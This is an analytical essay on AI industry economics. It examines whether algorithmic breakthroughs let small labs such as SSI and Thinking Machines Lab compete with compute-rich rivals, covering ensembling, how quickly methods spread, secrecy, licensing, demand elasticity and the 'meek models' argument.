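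With so little text, a model has to train on the same pages many times, and a large one soon begins to memorise them. Both projects prevent this partly with strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model's weights small and discourages it from fitting every detail of its training data.

The other main technique is ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. If ten models made unrelated errors, averaging would cut the variance of the error to a tenth. In practice, models that learn from the same text make many of the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two models' errors is r, averaging ten models cuts the variance to r + (1 − r)/10 of its original value. When r is 0.5, the variance falls to 55% with ten models and to about 50% with a hundred.

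In March 2026, Q Labs, which runs the Slowrun, announced a tenfold improvement in data efficiency. Its ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would from a billion (qlabs.sh, *NanoGPT Slowrun*, 2026). The standard model came from the speedrun, where contestants had tuned it for speed, and one reader in an online discussion of the *NanoGPT Slowrun* asked whether that made the comparison unfair. Another replied that the speedrun model also learns much more from its data than the original NanoGPT did, so it was harder to beat.

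The ensemble saved data by using much more compute. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP for each parameter and token. If each of the ten models read the 100 million tokens ten times, training them would take 6 × 18 billion parameters × 1 billion tokens, or about 10^20 FLOP. An ordinary model trained on a billion different tokens, with the usual 20 tokens per parameter, would have 50 million parameters and take 3 × 10^17 FLOP. On these assumptions, the ensemble needs a tenth of the ordinary model's data and about 360 times its compute.

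Using 360 times the usual compute is practical when the ordinary run would take a quarter of an hour on one chip, but no frontier developer could do it for its largest run. An ensemble also takes more compute to use, because all ten models have to process every request unless the developer distils them into one.

Q Labs considers the exchange worthwhile because compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. If it is right, and the methods still work with trillions of tokens, they will mainly help companies that have run out of data but still have chips to use. A small lab could benefit where data is scarce, as with records of a rare disease, because training on such a small dataset may cost only a few thousand dollars even with hundreds of times the normal compute.

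## What happens after a breakthrough

Suppose a research-first lab finds a method that gives the same results with a tenth of the compute. Its test models are still small, so it has nothing that customers would choose over Claude or GPT. To profit from selling a model, the lab has to get through several steps:

1. It checks that the method's advantage survives in larger tests.
2. It raises money and obtains a cluster big enough to train a model worth selling.
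3. It releases the model, and rivals learn that something better is possible.
4. The rivals work out the method and apply it on their own, larger clusters.

The lab's lead lasts from the third step to the fourth. In the table's example, the lab starts with a thirtieth of its rival's compute. Over the next 12 months, the lab increases its compute tenfold and the rival triples its own, about as fast as OpenAI's spending on compute is growing.

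| Situation | Lab's effective compute | Rival's effective compute | Lab's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, neither has the method | 1 | 30 | 30-fold behind |
| Today, only the lab has it | 10 | 30 | 3-fold behind |
| In 12 months, only the lab has it | 100 | 90 | Slightly ahead |
| In 12 months, both have it | 100 | 900 | 9-fold behind |

The lab takes a year to gain a narrow lead, then loses it when the rival copies the method. It ends up closer to the rival than it began only because it bought chips faster. If the method's advantage grows with compute, as the Transformer's did, the lab falls further behind than the last row shows.

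### Safe Superintelligence gets a bigger computer

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) appears to be at the second step. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a partnership with SSI and quoted Ilya Sutskever as saying, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up", and that a big Nvidia computer would let SSI do so. The announcement promised ten times as much compute but set no date. The 12-month deadline comes from SSI's post on X, which Dina quotes.

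SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to 余. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported in 2025 that Google's parent company was also an SSI shareholder. SSI's compute therefore depended on a company that trains Gemini, one of the models SSI would have to beat. Nvidia has less reason to hold SSI back, although it also supplies SSI's rivals.

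The deal is good evidence that SSI regards compute and algorithms as complements. In November 2025, Sutskever said SSI had enough compute to prove its approach correct. Eight months later, believing the research was ready, SSI arranged to get ten times as much. If its method had made large clusters unnecessary, SSI could have trained its system on the chips it already had. Co-founder Daniel Levy said on X that "deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer".

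The deal can't show that the method works or how much compute it saves. SSI would have made the same purchase if its small tests had been promising but inconclusive and it needed to run larger ones. SSI also hasn't said how much compute it had before, so outsiders can't tell whether ten times as much will bring it near the frontier.

Nvidia's reported $5 billion investment is slightly better evidence because Nvidia's staff saw the research, but the company also profits from selling the chips. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that Nvidia credited SSI with significant research milestones, but the announcement doesn't identify any.

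Rumours have circulated about an SSI model. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides owns shares in SSI, said the lab would launch a model in August 2026. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported speculation that the model could update its weights while reading a document, and argued that such a model would reduce the advantage of scale. No model had appeared by 25 November, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), which estimates a 40% chance that SSI will show the public nothing before 2029.

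Even if the rumour about the method is right, the conclusion about scale doesn't follow. A model that learns from use would learn most at the company with the most users, and updating its weights for each user would take compute that ordinary models don't need.

### How quickly earlier methods spread

Google's researchers published the Transformer in June 2017, along with code. A year later OpenAI, then a small non-profit, used the design in the first GPT model. Google used it too, most visibly in BERT, which it added to its search engine in 2019. But OpenAI was first to build a mass-market chatbot on the Transformer, releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google didn't offer the public a rival until 2023. All eight inventors eventually left Google, some to start companies such as Cohere and Character.AI.

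This history shows that a discoverer can easily lose the profits from its discovery, but not that they always go to the company with the most compute. Google had far more compute than OpenAI in 2018, but OpenAI was more willing to bet on ever larger language models and had no search business to protect. OpenAI still had to get much more compute, largely from Microsoft, to benefit from that bet. Google has since caught up. A small lab can't count on its rivals being so slow again, since every frontier developer has now seen how a company can fall behind by ignoring a new method.

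Reasoning models spread much faster, even though OpenAI tried to protect its method. When it released a preview of o1 in September 2024, it withheld the training recipe and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, so that rivals couldn't train on the full version. It did disclose that o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to reason. Rivals soon released their own reasoning models, though not all were as good as o1.

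| Developer | First public reasoning model | Time after o1's preview |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite preview, November 2024 | 10 weeks |
| Alibaba | QwQ preview, November 2024 | 11 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, December 2024 | 14 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 24 weeks |

DeepSeek published the full R1 model and most of its training method in January 2025, so any developer with a strong base model could use the same approach.

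Sutskever knows this case well, since NVIDIA credits him with leading the research behind o1. The dates probably make copying an unfamiliar idea look faster than it is. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement learning technique it later used for R1, so the rivals were partly finishing work they had already started. They could also add reasoning cheaply to models they already had. A new learning principle that replaced pre-training would force them to train new base models from scratch, so copying it might take a year or more.

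In the example at the start of this section, the lab needs 12 months to build its cluster. If it described its method on the first day and rivals took six months to copy it, they would be using the method before the lab's cluster was ready. If the lab kept the method secret until it released a model, it would have a six-month lead. SSI's silence therefore makes commercial sense whether or not its method is good.

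### Secrecy, speed and licensing

Secrecy becomes harder as a lab grows. Daniel Gross left SSI for Meta, which had reportedly just tried to buy SSI. Стаценко reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that a third of the team at Thinking Machines Lab has left, some for Meta. California law generally prevents employers from banning employees from joining a competitor. A lab can sue someone who takes documents or code, but it can do little about a general idea that a former employee remembers.

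SSI's plan to help Nvidia develop its hardware may also give competitors clues about SSI's method. If Nvidia designs a chip to suit that method, it will want to sell the chip to other developers too, and they may be able to guess what the new features are for. Dina notes that OpenAI is already using the same generation of Nvidia hardware that SSI will receive.

Secrecy also costs a lab revenue, because it can't sell a model that it shows to nobody. Once the lab starts selling the model, customers can collect its answers, and a rival can train its own model on them without learning how the lab trained the original.

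A lab can instead try to scale up before anyone copies it. Funding can come quickly, but hardware takes longer. The Nvidia deal came together within weeks, according to two people who spoke to Seetharaman, but SSI expects its extra compute to arrive over a year. Thinking Machines Lab signed its own agreement with Nvidia in March 2026 for systems due early in 2027. Speed helps most if the lab can turn a short lead into a lasting advantage, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, by building a large base of customers whose payments cover the next cluster.

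Licensing would let a lab profit from a new method without a cluster, even though the method would be worth most to the developers with the largest clusters. If a frontier developer spends $10 billion a year on training, a method that halves the compute needed could save it $5 billion. A licence fee of 10% of that saving would bring in $500 million a year from one customer.

The economist Kenneth Arrow described the difficulty in 1962. A buyer can't judge an idea without seeing it, but has less reason to pay after seeing it. A confidentiality agreement helps, and Nvidia's inspection of SSI's research shows that a lab can arrange such a viewing. Enforcing a licence is harder because a lab can't see which methods rivals use in their data centres. Patents haven't worked well either. Google has one on the Transformer, but its competitors have built an industry on the design. Finished software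 is easier to license than an idea, so Flapping Airplanes' chip software may be easier to sell than a discovery about learning.

### Thinking Machines Lab's niche

A lab can also sell to customers who don't need the strongest model. Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab does this with models that companies can adapt to their own work. In July 2026 it released its first model, Inkling, and let anyone download the weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) explains that companies can train Inkling further on their private data and run it on their own machines, which gives them more control over costs than most closed models do.

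Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion for each token. It trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Thinking Machines Lab says Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". It recommends the model for other qualities, including its ability to work with sound and images and a setting that controls how long it thinks. On a programming test, Inkling matched Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra with a third as many tokens.

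Inkling's pre-training took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming the usual 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. That is more than three times as much as DeepSeek's V3 took. At DeepSeek's cost per FLOP, it would cost about $18 million, excluding experiments and staff, a small part of the billions the lab has raised.

Inkling also shows how widely published methods spread. Its experts largely follow V3's design, including the adjustable number that keeps work evenly spread between them. Raschka reports that the lab began post-training with data from open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The lab made some less common choices too, such as adding short convolutions to every block of the network. So an American lab with billions of dollars built its first model partly on methods and data from Chinese companies, which had built on Google's Transformer.

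The lab doesn't expect to earn money from Inkling directly, according to Ghaffary (2026). Its revenue comes from Tinker, a service for adapting open models that became generally available in December 2025. Press reports in September put annualized revenue at more than $100 million or in the "hundreds of millions". FutureSearch (2026) estimates $150–250 million by late November, but the lab hasn't published a figure. Even the lowest figure would be good first-year revenue for a service that doesn't depend on having the best model.

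Investors, however, seem to want more than a niche. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the lab was discussing a valuation of at least $40 billion, around 200 times the middle of FutureSearch's revenue estimate. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reported that the lab hoped to raise $5–6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. When the lab announced an earlier agreement with Nvidia, it said it would use at least a gigawatt of computing for "frontier model training" as well as customisation (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). Yet FutureSearch gives it only a 14% chance of having a model in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index before 2028.

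Thinking Machines Lab sells a service and publishes its model, while SSI has released nothing. Yet both have taken money from Nvidia and committed to far more compute.

### Why efficiency can increase spending on compute

A method that needs less compute will reduce demand for chips if customers want a fixed amount of work from AI, but they usually want more when the price falls.

Suppose a law firm pays $10 per contract for a model to check 1,000 contracts a month. A new method cuts both the compute and the price per check to a tenth. The firm's total spending then depends on how many more checks it wants at $1 each.

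| Contracts checked each month | Monthly spending | Compute used, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at $10 (before) | $10,000 | — |
| 5,000 at $1 | $5,000 | Half |
| 10,000 at $1 | $10,000 | The same |
| 30,000 at $1 | $30,000 | Three times as much |

The firm might reach 30,000 by checking old contracts and early drafts that it used to skip. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If ε is constant and a method makes AI g times cheaper, total spending is multiplied by g^(ε − 1). Spending rises if ε is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. In the last row, ε is about 1.5.

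DeepSeek's release of R1 provided a rough test. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. Yet Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to 80% more capital spending for 2026 than in 2025. The fear was clearly wrong over that period. We can't infer ε from the rise in spending, though, because models also became more capable, which would have increased demand even at the old prices.

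Frontier developers also have reason to keep using compute after a breakthrough because they sign contracts for it years ahead. A company that has to pay for a cluster anyway will use a more efficient method to train a larger model or serve more customers. If demand still failed to keep up with the gains in efficiency, developers would have spare chips and rental prices would fall. That would hurt Nvidia and the cloud companies but help small labs, which could rent the surplus cheaply.

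### The case for "meek" models

The opposing argument is that big clusters will eventually give little advantage. Hans Gundlach, who later led the MIT experiments on Transformers and LSTMs, made this case with Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025). "Meek" models are models trained on a limited budget. The paper argues that returns to compute shrink so much that even a company whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will end up with only slightly better models.

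The reasoning follows from a scaling law with a floor. If S is a small lab's effective compute and R is its rival's, the difference between their errors is

gap = A × (S^(−α) − R^(−α))

The rival's term can't fall below zero, so the gap can't exceed A × S^(−α). That limit shrinks as S grows, and S grows even on a fixed budget because chips become cheaper and methods improve.

In the next example, the rival starts with 30 times the small lab's compute and triples its budget every year, while the small lab's budget stays the same. Cheaper chips and better methods, which both labs can use, multiply effective compute by four each year. The exponent α is 0.15, roughly what the Chinchilla law implies when a developer balances model size and data. Errors are measured above the floor and scaled so that the small lab starts at 100.

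| Year | Rival's compute advantage | Small lab's error | Rival's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30-fold | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 4 | 2,430-fold | 44 | 14 | 30 |
| 8 | 197,000-fold | 19 | 3 | 16 |

The rival's advantage in compute grows more than 6,000-fold, but its lead in error falls by more than half.

The mathematics is correct, and the main dispute is whether a smaller gap in error means a smaller gap in usefulness. The small lab's error is less than twice its rival's in year 0 but about six times its rival's by year 8. This ratio matters a great deal in long tasks. If a model gets 1% of steps wrong and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time. A model that gets 0.2% wrong will finish it 82% of the time. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues use, where capability rises with the logarithm of compute, the rival's lead in the table would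 keep growing.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson anticipate this objection and argue that differences in prediction error reflect important differences in ability. Current models provide some evidence for both sides. The table compares Inkling with Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models when Inkling came out, using scores that Thinking Machines Lab published.

| Test | Inkling | Claude Fable 5 |
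|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 79.8% | 63.5% |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Pro) | 54.3% | 80.0% |
| Expert questions without tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 29.7% | 53.3% |

Inkling nearly matches Fable 5 in competition mathematics, where neither model can score much higher, and it is ahead at following instructions. Fable 5 leads by more than 20 points on the two harder tests. The models also differ in data and methods, and Anthropic hasn't published Fable 5's training compute, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the pattern that small models come close on a test once it becomes easy, and by then the leading developers are selling models that can do harder tasks.

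Another limit of the argument is that it assumes developers keep training models to predict the same kind of text. Reinforcement learning gives developers new goals with errors of their own, and each new goal can restart the race. The argument also assumes that everyone benefits equally from better methods. In Gundlach's later experiments, the most important advance of the period helped large models much more than small ones, which weakens that assumption.

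If Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are right, a lab with a breakthrough has less to fear from larger rivals, which would gain little by running its method on 30 times the compute. But it would also have to compete with still smaller labs, which could copy the method and come close to its results on a modest budget. Customers would benefit most, and the original lab might struggle to charge enough to repay billions of dollars of investment.
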